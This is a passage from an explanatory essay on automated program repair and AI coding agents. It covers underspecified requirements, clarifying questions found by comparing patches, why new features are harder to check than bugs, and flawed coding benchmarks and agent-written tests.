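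On the repaired tasks, the small model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. On unchanged tasks, a second measurement gave the same result as the first. In one task, adding one sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. These are the best cases, because only 184 of 588 attempted repairs met the researchers' standards.

The model also didn't have to notice that anything was missing. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes a closer test of this, a simulated software company called SWE-CoWork. The agent receives an assignment, while 26 simulated colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. These figures don't distinguish failing to ask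 colleagues from failing to use their answers.

A harness could find useful questions by comparing candidate patches. Wang and colleagues searched for inputs on which an agent's patch and the developers' patch differ, and the same search works on two patches by the agent. For the SymPy bug, it could produce the question "Should a point with an imaginary coordinate raise an error when evaluation is off?" A maintainer can answer that without reading code, and the answer rules out one patch and gives the harness a new test. But if all the candidates share the same mistake, the search will find no difference to ask about.

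### Why new features are hardest

A bug report at least describes something the program does wrong. Suppose the shop from the earlier example instead receives the request "Offer free shipping on large orders." Every existing test passes, so the MaxSAT formula for locating faults contains no contradiction. The solver can keep every statement, so its diagnosis is empty. No input fails until someone decides what counts as a large order.

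Suppose the shop's owner then gives two examples in which an order worth 120 should ship free and one worth 80 shouldn't. The first is now a failing input, and the loop can start. But any threshold above 80 and up to 120 passes both tests. These patches differ only in that number, so preferring the smallest edit doesn't help choose between them. The examples also leave open whether the offer applies abroad, and whether the shop should count the order's value before or after a discount.

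Researchers have sometimes treated feature requests as bugs. According to Qi and colleagues, 36 of the 105 "defects" in GenProg's evaluation were deliberate changes in functionality. SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, takes its tasks from the history of feature changes in real projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. Some descriptions omit requirements that the tests enforce, some tests require details that nobody specified, and others pass incomplete features.

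Tests written by agents have the same problem. In *SWEPatchTest*, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted 79% of correct patches on tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, but 34% on tasks from DeepSWE, which involve building new features. Its tests for the DeepSWE tasks also rejected more of the incorrect patches (97%, compared with 83%), so they were stricter overall. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but a likely reason is that a new feature can be built correctly in many ways, and the model's tests require the choices it happened to make.

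A new feature is easier to check if a general specification already covers it, but most features have none. New optimisations in LLVM are an exception, because the optimised program must still behave like the original.

Localisation changes too, because the harness has no faulty code to cut out. Someone has to decide where the new code belongs, as the programmer using SKETCH did when placing holes by hand. FrontierCode's maintainers do part of this by limiting which files an agent may change and how many lines. These limits can keep a feature from spreading through the codebase, but the shop's owner still has to choose the threshold.
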